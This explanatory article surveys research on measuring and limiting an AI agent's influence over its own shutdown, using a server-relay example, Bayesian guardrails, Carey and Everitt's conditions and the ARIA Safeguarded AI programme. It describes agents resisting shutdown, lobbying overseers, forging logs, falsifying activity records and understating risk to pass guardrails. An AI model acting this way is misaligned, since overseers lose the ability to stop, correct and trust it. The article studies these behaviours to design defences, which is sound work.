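# Outside estimates of an AI's influence over its own shutdown

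## What does it mean to measure an AI's influence over its own shutdown?

Shutdown influence is the change an AI system's action makes to the probability that people shut the system down. The idea comes from research on the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI agent (a system that chooses and takes actions in pursuit of a goal) that works well and still lets people switch it off. One answer is a rule that forbids the agent to change the probability of its own shutdown by more than a small amount. Applying this rule requires an estimate of shutdown influence for every action the agent proposes. The acting agent could make these estimates itself. Other proposals assign them to an estimator, which is either a separate model or the overseers, the people with the authority to shut the agent down.

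### Why an agent might affect its own shutdown

An agent can resist a stop order without having a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and models a robot that can act at once, propose the action and wait for a human's veto, or switch itself off. A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human sometimes vetoes good actions. A robot that is unsure what the human wants does better to wait, provided the human chooses rationally, because a veto is evidence that the action is bad. The incentive to wait shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

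*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) quantifies the problem with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each one. It earns 1 for each electric car both before and after the press. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of the sixth time step. It can give up one car in ten to lobby for a later press, and it did so whenever lobbying had any effect. When one round of lobbying could delay the press by at least 1.5 steps, people never pressed the button during the factory's 25-step life. Holtman then raised the reward for electric cars made after the press. At exactly 2, the agent stopped lobbying, and above 2, it lobbied for an earlier press.

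Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such reasoning applies to every capable agent, because an agent whose goals include respect for human preferences may have no overall reason to stay on. He also reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A Google DeepMind team later removed the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down. The models may therefore have resisted more because of unclear instructions than because of any goal of survival. A rule on shutdown influence applies either way, because overseers lose the off switch whether an update breaks it by accident or by design.

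### From a shutdown button to a rule

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get others to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
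5. Otherwise it pursues its normal task.

The bans on preventing and causing a press of the shutdown button both concern the probability of a press. Soares and colleagues compare that probability after a manipulative action with the probability after a "default" action. They prove that if shutdown gives the agent too little utility, it will sacrifice some utility to make a press less likely, and if shutdown gives it too much, it will sacrifice some to make a press more likely. None of the designs they examined met all five requirements.

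A limit on influence avoids this balancing of payoffs by forbidding any action whose shutdown influence exceeds a threshold, however useful the action would be. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes an absolute duty not to interfere with the shutdown button. As with other absolute duties, almost every action carries some small risk of breaking this one, so a threshold of zero would forbid almost everything. The paper therefore proposes rounding the expected violation, so that small enough risks count as zero.

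### The definition, and a server example

Let S be the event that the acting agent shuts down, a the proposed action and a0 the default action, such as doing nothing. Then

shutdown influence of a = P(S | do(a)) − P(S | do(a0)).

A negative value means the action makes shutdown less likely. S must be defined carefully, because an agent that hands its work to a copy and then stops has not stopped in any useful sense. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore counts a system as shut down only when its subagents have also shut down.

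The "do" marks an intervention. Suppose an agent usually proposes software updates just after an outage, and overseers usually stop the agent after an outage. Updates and shutdowns will then be correlated in the records even if no update ever caused a shutdown. With do(a), the action is set by hand, whatever would normally have led to it, so the resulting probability of shutdown doesn't reflect that correlation. In a causal model, this means replacing the mechanism that normally determines the action with a constant.

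Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers, and its overseers' stop order reaches it through a relay, a small program that passes the order on. The agent proposes a software update, and the default action is to leave the software alone. The overseers are going to send the stop order tonight. Under the default, the order works with probability 0.98.

If the update is certain to disable the relay, shutdown has probability 0 and the influence is 0 − 0.98 = −0.98. If the update disables the relay with probability 0.01, shutdown has probability 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702, and the influence is −0.0098. A threshold of 0.05 on the size of the influence blocks the first update and allows the second.

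However, such updates can have a large combined influence even if each would pass alone. If a hundred of them each have an independent 1 percent chance of permanently disabling the relay, the probability that it still works afterward is about 0.37, and their combined influence is about −0.62. Barrington sees the same weakness in his rounding and suggests rounding more finely as the agent uses up its allowance of risk.

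The size of the influence depends on the assumption that the overseers will send the order. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that they send it, and nothing else can stop the agent. The update that certainly destroys the relay now lowers the probability of shutdown from 0.0098 to 0, an influence of only −0.0098. The agent could therefore dismantle its off switch when an order is unlikely and stay under the threshold. A check on whether the switch works has to assume that the order is sent. The relay example does this except where it gives a probability for the order.

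The default action needs the same scrutiny. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) penalises any change in the predicted probability that the off switch works, measured against an imaginary action that leaves the world exactly as it is. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the risk of harm from an output with the risk from abstaining, using log-odds rather than a difference of probabilities. Real inaction can leave the world worse off. If the relay's security certificate expires at midnight and only the agent can renew it, doing nothing leaves the overseers without a switch, yet its influence is zero by definition. Renewing the certificate has an influence of +0.98, so a rule against large changes in either direction would forbid it.

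### Three routes, and which influence counts

An agent can change the probability of shutdown in three ways:

- **Disabling the mechanism.** The update overwrites the relay, and the order never arrives.
- **Changing the overseers' decision.** Holtman's lobbying works this way. The server agent could get the same effect by scheduling a data migration so that a stop at midnight would destroy customer records.
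- **Changing what the overseers can see.** The update stops writing failed backups to the log, and nobody learns of a reason to send the order.

If only the overseers' order can stop the agent, the probability of shutdown is the probability that they send the order times the probability that it works. Tampering with the relay changes the probability that the order works, while pressure, concealment and honest information all change the probability that the overseers send it.

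Suppose the agent finds that its own backup job is corrupting files. The overseers will send the stop order with probability 0.05 if the agent keeps quiet and 0.60 if it reports the fault. The probability of shutdown is then 0.049 if it keeps quiet and 0.588 if it reports, so the honest report has an influence of +0.539. That is more than fifty times the size of the risky update's influence, and a rule that limits changes in both directions would forbid the report.

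The rule could instead limit only reductions in the chance of shutdown. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, since he does not assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. This change lets an agent report honestly even if the report makes shutdown more likely. But it does not rule out the case that worried Soares and colleagues, in which an agent deliberately does harm so that its programmers will press the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps both limits, so that a well-designed agent neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown.

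A limit on reductions alone also fails to separate honest reassurance from deception. Suppose the overseers wrongly suspect the agent of corrupting files and will send the order with probability 0.60. The agent reassures them by showing its genuine logs, and the probability falls to 0.05. The influence is −0.539. An agent that really is corrupting files and reassures them with forged logs can have exactly the same influence. Soares and colleagues noticed a milder case, in which an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent safe may thereby persuade its programmers not to press the button. Nobody would call that manipulation. A rule therefore has to specify which changes it counts. One way is to make an honest report the default action. Showing the genuine logs then has an influence of zero, and the forgery is measured against what the overseers would have done had they known the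 truth.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt draw the line by setting conditions on the agent and the overseers together. Their own example is a chatbot that profits from long conversations. It can steer the talk so that the user never asks it to stop, or it can ignore the request and open a new chat window. They set a separate condition for each danger, and a third for a loophole that remains:

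- **Obedience:** if the overseers request shutdown, the agent shuts down with probability 1. The request is an intervention here, so the condition covers requests that the overseers would never in fact make.
- **Vigilance:** the overseers request shutdown whenever, given the information they have and the way the agent actually behaves, letting it continue has a lower expected value for them than stopping it.
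- **Caution:** shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least zero, where zero is a neutral outcome. This rules out an agent that escapes shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for the overseers. Wherever continuing would be worse than stopping, vigilant overseers request a shutdown and an obedient agent stops. Everywhere else, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as one that always shuts down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero.

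The conditions settle most of the server cases. Overwriting the relay violates obedience, and the midnight migration violates caution. Genuine logs that clear the agent preserve vigilance, because the overseers no longer have a reason to stop it. Forged logs violate vigilance if the agent does enough damage that, on average, the overseers would be better off stopping it. But if faults are rare, an agent that forges its logs may still be worth running on average, in which case the forgery technically satisfies the definition.

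Obedience is also a stricter requirement than any limit on influence. A relay that works only 98 times in 100 fails to meet it. Those failures don't count as shutdown influence, which measures only departures from the default, because the default includes the off switch's existing flaws.

Obedience is easier to judge than vigilance or caution. It is a matter of cause and effect, so an estimator can judge it by knowing how the relay works. Vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the overseers. Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who could write that down accurately could build an agent to pursue it directly and would have much less need of a shutdown instruction. They suggest partial substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseers. Nayebi similarly uses separate terms for keeping the switch usable and for truthfulness.

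### Whose probabilities?

The estimator needs a way to arrive at the figure of 1 percent for the risky update. Suppose it considers two theories, each a complete hypothesis about how the world produces the data. In the first, the update leaves the relay alone, and in the second, it overwrites the relay's settings. The estimator starts by giving the second theory a probability of 0.10. It then sees the update pass a trial run that a harmless update always passes and a harmful one passes one time in eleven. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's starting probability by the chance of that result under that theory, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which leaves the second theory with exactly 0.01. The probabilities after the data are called the posterior, and they give an influence of −0.0098.

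The acting agent may have read the relay's source code and found that the update writes to the same file. Using the agent's probabilities, the update's influence is −0.98, and both parties have done the arithmetic correctly.

The difference affects what a guardrail does, because a guardrail is a check that runs before each action and blocks it if the estimated risk passes a threshold. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares several guardrails that can assign different risks to the same action, because some average over all the theories and others use the most alarming theory that is still plausible. With a threshold of 0.05, a guardrail that averages over the estimator's posterior lets the update through, but it would block the update if it used the acting agent's probabilities.

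This can happen even when the estimator is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events it gives a probability of 1 percent happen about 1 percent of the time. Over thousands of updates, it can still approve the one in a hundred that destroys the relay. Nayebi computes his penalty from the acting agent's own posterior, which would catch this update as long as the agent calculates it honestly. An outside estimator doesn't rely on the agent's honesty, but it lacks what the agent learned from the source code.

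## Why have someone other than the acting agent make the estimate?

Suppose the server agent's developers reward it for every update it installs, and a guardrail blocks any update whose estimated influence is larger than 0.05 in size. If the agent supplies the estimate, it can install the update by reporting −0.04 but not by reporting −0.06, so it gains from reporting a smaller influence.

Training on reward pushes down an agent's estimates of its own influence over its shutdown, even if the agent never plans to deceive anyone. When an estimate is too low, the update goes through and the agent gets its reward, but when it is too high, the guardrail blocks the update and the agent gets nothing. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, therefore argue for supervisory models outside the agent that aren't rewarded in training for the effects of their predictions, such as the Predictor from Bengio's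 organisation LawZero.

An outside estimate doesn't help if the estimator gets its facts from the agent. Lu and Bengio describe agents in an OpenAI security evaluation that found ways to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. The architecture Lu and Bengio propose includes a monitor that receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. The monitor doesn't query the agent or write to any storage the agent can access, because a capable agent might change its behaviour if it noticed the monitor.

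A separate estimator is also easier to test. Auditors can run it on a thousand old updates with known results and count how often the events it gave a 1 percent chance happened. If they tested the agent's own estimates this way, a capable agent might recognise the test and behave differently. Test results for a separate estimator also stay useful when developers replace the agent, provided the new one proposes similar updates.

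Lu and Bengio leave it to people to set the risk thresholds, define the unacceptable harms and choose which decisions need human approval. People lose much of that control if the agent computes the estimate they compare with the threshold. An agent that halves all its estimates in effect raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 without anyone changing the settings.

### The case for leaving it inside

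The acting agent often has the best information, as it did after reading the relay's source code. The estimator could read the code too, but it would then have to repeat the agent's work on every proposal, and human overseers would need far longer than the agent.

False alarms are a further drawback. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 updates a month, of which 10 would break the relay. An estimator that catches 90 percent of the harmful updates and wrongly blocks 3 percent of the harmless ones will block 9 harmful updates and about 30 harmless ones. About three-quarters of its alarms will be false, and the overseers may learn to ignore them.

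A guardrail could use both the agent's estimate and the outside one, and act on the more alarming of the two. Since the agent gains from reporting little influence, its report of a large influence is believable, and in the relay case an honest report of −0.98 would block the update. But this rule gives the agent no reason to make that report. A more demanding rule blocks every update unless someone proves it safe, which gives the agent a reason to share what it knows.

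### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a family of designs of this kind, each with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. For the server agent, it would describe which files an update can change, how the relay uses those files, and what happens when a stop order arrives. It gives probabilities where the outcome is uncertain. Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models by how far people can check them, ranking a learned simulator that nobody can inspect below a causal model that experts have audited.

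The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme that builds on the design, gives a form very close to shutdown influence: an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. "The update does not reduce the overseers' ability to shut the system down" could then become

P(H | do(u), do(order)) ≥ P(H | do(a0), do(order)) − 0.05,

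where u is the update, a0 is doing nothing, and H means that the agent and all its subagents halt within a minute of the order. The term do(order) makes the model assume that the overseers send the order, so the agent can't pass by dismantling the relay at a quiet time. The inequality should hold for an order sent at any moment in, say, the next 30 days. Since the order works with probability 0.98 under the default, an update passes if the order still works with probability at least 0.93.

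This specification has a gap when doing nothing is dangerous. If the relay's certificate is about to expire, the probability of H may be close to zero both with the update and under the default, so an update that wrecks the relay passes. The gap closes if H must also have a probability of at least 0.93, whatever the default gives. The specification also covers only the mechanism, not pressure on the overseers or concealment from them. To cover those, the world model would have to describe how people decide, which is much harder for experts to audit than a model of a relay.

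The **verifier** checks that the action meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check. Suppose an analysis of the update's code shows that the update can write only to the website's folder, and that nothing in that folder affects the relay. The order then works with probability 0.98 with or without the update, so the influence is zero. When a full proof isn't feasible, weaker verification can bound the probability of harm, as Bayesian guardrails try to do.

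Anyone can write the proof, including the acting agent. Ammann wants AI systems to do the hard work of searching for proofs while a small, trusted program checks them. An agent that has read the relay's code can therefore use what it learned without anyone having to trust it. But the verifier receives only the information the agent needs for its proof. If nobody finds a proof, the guardrail blocks the update, even though the update may be harmless.

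### Objections to the design

Critics object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model has to cover only what matters for the specification, and that it can err on the side of caution where details are uncertain. This answer works well for a relay with ten files and one network connection, but less well for an agent with access to the whole company. Suppose a nightly clean-up script deletes the relay's settings whenever it finds a newer version of the website. If the model omits the script, the verifier can produce a valid proof that a website update is safe, even though the update would disable the relay. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs grow, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. She also wants monitors that compare new observations with the model while the system runs. Such a monitor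 might detect the missing settings, but only after the script had deleted them.

The specification is also hard to write. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. If the specification lists the processes that must halt, an agent can satisfy it by moving its work to a process that isn't on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a safety specification only has to exclude certain harms, not capture everything people value. That helps a great deal with shutdown, where the harm is fairly concrete. Adding "all its subagents" to the list covers the unlisted process, but the world model then has to track every copy the agent might make.

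The third complaint is about the effort that proofs require. Formal methods have protected some important systems. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She also says that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work.

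Faster proof-writing can't remove every limit. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break his safety conditions. Given any program, one can describe an agent that misbehaves only if the program eventually stops running. Deciding whether each such agent ever misbehaves would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A guardrail can avoid this by blocking whatever it cannot certify and by checking a limited period, such as the 30 days above. Dalrymple and colleagues also rely on finite periods of deployment.

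### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. An early call for proposals, Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI*, described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with safety guarantees like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

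The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains why Dalrymple stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work into mathematical tools for modelling and proof, and dropped a planned second round of projects on computer-controlled physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that those projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than general-purpose chat access, but the programme had wrongly assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

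Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

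A relay with a machine-checked proof that it delivers every stop order would fit the programme's new direction well. The original ambition was closer to a gatekeeper that checks everything a general-purpose agent might do to the relay, which no one has demonstrated. ARIA changed direction because of the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, so the change isn't evidence that the mathematics failed.

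### What happens after a block

Blocking an action is safe only if the agent can safely do nothing. Suppose the relay's certificate expires at midnight, and the agent needs 20 minutes to renew it. At 11:30 the agent proposes a 15-minute backup job. A guardrail that checks only the job's immediate result approves it, because the relay will still be working at 11:45. But by then the agent can no longer finish the renewal in time, and blocking its next action won't keep the relay working.

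Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), treat this as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time. They define a safety margin ℓ that falls below zero when the system fails. For the relay, ℓ could be the number of minutes left on its certificate. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ),

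which is the smallest margin the system will reach if it does everything it can to stay safe. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable. The guardrail estimates this value for each proposed action and lets the action through if recovery would still be possible afterward. Otherwise it substitutes an action from a fallback policy, which it has learned together with the monitor. At 11:30 it would replace the backup job with the renewal.

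Pandya and colleagues trained such a guardrail from a language model with one billion parameters and tested it on a simulated car among obstacles. Acting alone, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 85.2 percent for a version that could see the simulator's true state. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, did so in 39.5 percent. The same guardrail also improved the success rates of driving agents with up to eight billion parameters, without access to their weights. This is some evidence that an outside estimator can be smaller than the agent it guards, at least in a simple simulation with clear measures of failure.

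They also tested a guardrail that could only stop the car. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash, whereas a real car would have kept moving. It didn't help the car reach its goal more often. Adding a separate recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor looked one step ahead and often raised the alarm too late.

The trained guardrail overestimated its own fallback, approving 44 percent of the actions after which the fallback failed. It also needed a simulator that showed when things went wrong, and it learned one fixed definition of failure. Engineers could build such a simulator for a relay, but simulating how overseers respond to a misleading log would be much harder.

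Dalrymple and colleagues also require a trustworthy backup system. For the server agent, the backup might restore the last working version, keep the relay running and call a human. The acting agent shouldn't supply the backup, because blocking a dangerous action would then return control to the system that proposed it.

Lu and Bengio allow other responses, including extra controls, human review and a request for a revised plan. Revising a plan can save useful work, but repeated attempts weaken the check. If an estimator wrongly approves 1 percent of harmful plans, and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 100 harmful versions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. Limiting retries, then requiring human review, would reduce this risk.

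### Building the restraint into the agent

Nayebi's design avoids the outside check by making access to the switch part of what the agent wants. The agent scores each outcome on five terms, in descending order of weight:

1. It waits for human approval.
2. It keeps the off switch usable.
3. It tells the truth.
4. It avoids irreversible effects.
5. It does its task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a breach of the safety terms. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent that maximises this score exactly will wait for approval, tell the truth and leave the switch's chance of working unchanged. Such an agent gains nothing by understating its influence, because it aims to keep that influence small. This applies only if training has really given the agent these values.

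Nayebi's single-round bound on failure allows for two kinds of error:

P(failure) ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error).

Planning error is how far the agent's choices fall short of the best available score. Model error is the largest gap between the learned score and the true one. C gets smaller as the designers increase the margins between the weights. With weights of 12, 8, 6, 4 and 1, a task score between −1 and 1, and the most favourable value of the remaining constant, C is about 0.83. If both errors are 0.01 on a total score that can vary by 50 points, the probability of failure is at most about 4 percent. If the model error is 0.3, the bound reaches 100 percent, so it gives no guarantee.

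Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is a kind of average, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error. An agent could judge thousands of ordinary updates almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the one that overwrites the relay. The bound covers acting without approval, lying and irreversible effects, but it covers damage to the switch only if the designers include the switch among the things the fourth term protects.

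The theorem for many rounds is much weaker. It uses a discount factor γ, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one round of delay, and requires every margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible total of the weighted terms. One of the margins can be no larger than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a reward two rounds away at most at about 1 percent of its full worth, so it hardly plans ahead. The bound on failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round. Ranking the values may still be a good way to build an agent, but the theorem offers almost no assurance about an agent that works for hours.

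The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a different approach, in which the agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. With some further conditions, this makes it act as if it could not affect the probability of shutdown at any moment.

Suppose the server agent can spend an hour disabling the relay. With the relay intact, it completes 5 tasks if it stops tonight and 10 if it runs until tomorrow. With the relay disabled, it completes 4 or 9, but its chance of stopping tonight falls from 98 percent to 1 percent. An ordinary agent that maximises its expected number of tasks disables the relay, because that raises the expected number from 5.1 to 8.95. Thornley's agent ignores the change in probability. Whether it stops tonight or runs until tomorrow, it completes one task fewer with the relay disabled, so it leaves the relay alone.

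Thornley argues that this indifference is easier to train than an aversion to resisting shutdown. Whether an action counts as resistance depends on what people want. For example, an agent may avoid shutdown by manipulating its user or by satisfying them, and only the manipulation is resistance. Indifference is a simpler target, since developers can give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. He proposes training for indifference as a third line of defence, in case training fails to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

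However, an agent that ignores its influence on shutdown won't take care to avoid damaging the switch by accident. Suppose a software update would let it complete 6 tasks if it is shut down tonight or 11 if it is shut down tomorrow, but would also overwrite the shutdown relay. Thornley's agent installs the update because it would complete more tasks with it than without it in either case. The agent's indifference removes its motive to attack the switch, but someone still has to estimate what the update will do to the relay.

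## How would a Bayesian guardrail bound the risk?

An estimator that considers several theories has to combine their predictions into one number that a guardrail can compare with its threshold. An average weighted by each theory's posterior can be low even when one unlikely theory predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., UAI 2025) proposes using the most cautious theory that is still plausible, and proves that, under certain conditions, the true risk is no higher than the risk this theory predicts.

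They illustrate the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. If the members vote on whether an action is harmful, the majority may overrule the one who is right. If the committee instead uses the highest risk any member predicts, it can't underestimate the danger, because that includes the correct member's prediction. Real theories differ in plausibility, though, and anyone can invent an alarming one, so a guardrail also needs a rule for which theories to take seriously.

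### Theories, data and harm

Bengio and colleagues start with a list of theories, which may be infinite, like the list of all computer programs. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible set of data. It also assigns a probability to a harm event H, given the data so far and the proposed action. (H stands for harm here, not for halting as in the safety specification above.) For the server agent, H could be the agent continuing to run after the overseers send the stop order.

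Each theory has a prior, its probability before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule turns the priors into posteriors. One theory on the list, the true theory, describes the process that generates the data. The paper's bounds all require the true theory to have a prior above zero.

The developers need a source of data that carries information about harm, but they don't have to define harm exactly, since different theories can interpret it differently. The paper leaves the design of that data source to future work.

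### A bound for independent data

Proposition 3.3 covers data that arrive as independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated rolls of the same die. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the risk that the theory predicts, and picks the theory with the largest product. With probability 1, there comes a point in the data after which

risk under the true theory ≤ risk under the theory the guardrail picks.

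The proof relies on the true theory having the highest posterior once there is enough data. Suppose the relay delivers 98 percent of stop orders, but a rival theory predicts 90 percent. If 98 out of 100 test orders get through, the odds in favour of the true theory grow about 170-fold. Once the true theory leads, any other theory the guardrail picks has a lower posterior but at least as large a product of posterior and risk. Its predicted risk must therefore be at least as high as the true risk.

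The bound starts to hold for all actions at the same moment, because that moment depends only on the posteriors. But nobody can tell from the data whether that moment has passed. The server agent's data also aren't independent, because each update changes the system that later updates run on, and the overseers learn from past faults.

### A bound for any data

Proposition 4.5 does not assume independence. The true theory's posterior may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far below the prior. For any δ between 0 and 1, the posterior never drops below δ times the prior, with probability at least 1 − δ.

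The trial run from the earlier relay example shows why. Suppose the update really does overwrite the relay, so that the true theory is the one that started with a probability of 0.10. One time in eleven, the update passes the trial anyway, and the theory's posterior falls to 0.01. Otherwise the update fails the trial, and the posterior rises to 1. The inverse of the posterior, 1 divided by it, starts at 10. Its expected value after the trial is

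(1/11) × 100 + (10/11) × 1 = 10.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the inverse never rises on average, whatever kind of data the true theory generates. They compare it to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make a profit. If the price had more than a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying at the start and selling if it did. The chance must therefore be at most one in ten. In the trial run, the inverse grows tenfold one time in eleven, close to that limit.

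The guardrail uses this fact to draw up a shortlist. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α between 0 and 1, and a smaller α gives a longer shortlist. Proposition 4.5 says that if

α < δ × (prior of the true theory),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk of every action at every time is no higher than the highest risk that any theory on the shortlist predicts.

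To prove this, Bengio and colleagues need only show that the true theory stays on the shortlist. With probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never drops below δ times its prior, and that product is more than α. Since the combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory always qualifies in that case. The highest prediction on the shortlist is then at least as high as the true theory's.

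In the trial example, a δ of 0.05 requires an α below 0.005. The theory that the update overwrites the relay still has a posterior of 0.01 after the trial, so it stays on the shortlist. The guardrail uses that theory's prediction of −0.98 and blocks the update, which the averaging guardrail allowed with an average of −0.0098.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds simultaneously for every update the agent ever proposes, even if the agent chooses its proposals to exploit the guardrail. The risks of the approved updates still add up.

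### From harm to shutdown influence

The paper bounds the probability of harm, not shutdown influence. Extending it to shutdown takes a step that Bengio and colleagues don't take themselves. Their proof of Proposition 3.3 goes through Lemma 3.2, which covers any bounded, non-negative quantity that depends on the theory and the data. The size of the shutdown influence is such a quantity:

f = |P(S | do(a)) − P(S | do(a0))|,

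with both probabilities taken from the same theory. It always lies between 0 and 1, so the lemma applies with f in place of the probability of harm. The shortlist argument carries over too, because it needs only the true theory's presence on the list.

The estimator has to subtract the probabilities within each theory before taking the largest value. Suppose theory A gives shutdown a probability of 0.98 with or without an update, while theory B gives it 0.50 without the update and 0 with it. Theory B predicts an influence of −0.50, but comparing the highest probabilities across theories would suggest that the update has no influence, because the highest is 0.98 in both cases.

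Now suppose the server agent proposes a new update, and the estimator has three theories about it:

- **Harmless** (posterior 0.90): the update leaves the relay alone, and the probability of shutdown doesn't change.
- **Delay** (posterior 0.08): the update slows the relay, so some orders arrive too late, and the probability of shutdown falls by 0.05.
- **Overwrite** (posterior 0.02): the update destroys the relay's settings, and the probability of shutdown falls by 0.98.

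The average fall is 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0236. The rule from Proposition 3.3 selects the theory with the largest of the three products, 0, 0.004 and 0.0196. That is the overwrite theory, so the rule uses its full prediction of 0.98.

With an α of 0.05, the delay theory makes the shortlist, because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049. The overwrite theory would need a posterior of at least 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so it stays off, and the highest remaining prediction is 0.05. With an α of 0.01, the overwrite theory needs only 0.01 and makes the list. A threshold of 0.1 then leads to these decisions:

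| Rule | Estimated fall in shutdown probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the posterior | 0.0236 | Allow |
| Largest product (Proposition 3.3) | 0.98 | Block |
| Shortlist (Proposition 4.5), α = 0.05 | 0.05 | Allow |
| Shortlist (Proposition 4.5), α = 0.01 | 0.98 | Block |

The shortlist's verdict changes when α crosses 0.02, so the choice of α matters as much as the evidence about the update. If the overwrite theory is true and had a prior of 0.10, an α of 0.05 satisfies the proposition's condition only when δ is above 0.5, which means the guarantee could fail half the time. An α of 0.01 lowers that threshold to 0.1, and a 99 percent guarantee needs an α below 0.001.

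Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no shortlist. The bound is the largest product of posterior and risk, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With a δ of 0.05 and a prior of 0.10, this gives 0.0196 / 0.005 = 3.92 for the update, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Theories that no data can separate

Proposition 3.3 assumes that any two theories on the list give different probabilities to the data. This assumption easily fails for shutdown. If nobody has ever installed the update, the theory that it will overwrite the relay and the theory that it will barely affect the relay can fit every past log entry equally well. Bayes' rule then multiplies both posteriors by the same factor for each entry, so their ratio never changes.

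The largest-product rule can then stay wrong indefinitely. Suppose the overwrite theory is true but has a posterior of 0.02, and a rival with a posterior of 0.98 predicts a fall of only 0.03. The products are 0.0196 for the overwrite theory and 0.0294 for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's figure of 0.03 and approves an update that will destroy the relay. Another million log entries of the same kind wouldn't change the decision. One fix is to treat theories that agree on all possible data as a single theory and use the most alarming prediction among them.

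The shortlist rule doesn't assume that the theories are distinct. It keeps the overwrite theory on the shortlist as long as α is at most 0.02, and here too it blocks the update because evidence is lacking.

Bengio's 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* explains why such ties arise in general. Several causal models can fit even infinite data from passive observation equally well, because they may disagree only about interventions that nobody has tried. Bengio argues that ordinary training tends to settle on one of these models and ignore the rest, which makes an AI confidently wrong. Engineers could break the tie by installing the update on a copy of the server, but that wouldn't rule out theories in which the real server differs from the copy in some way that matters.

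### Tampering with the record of harm

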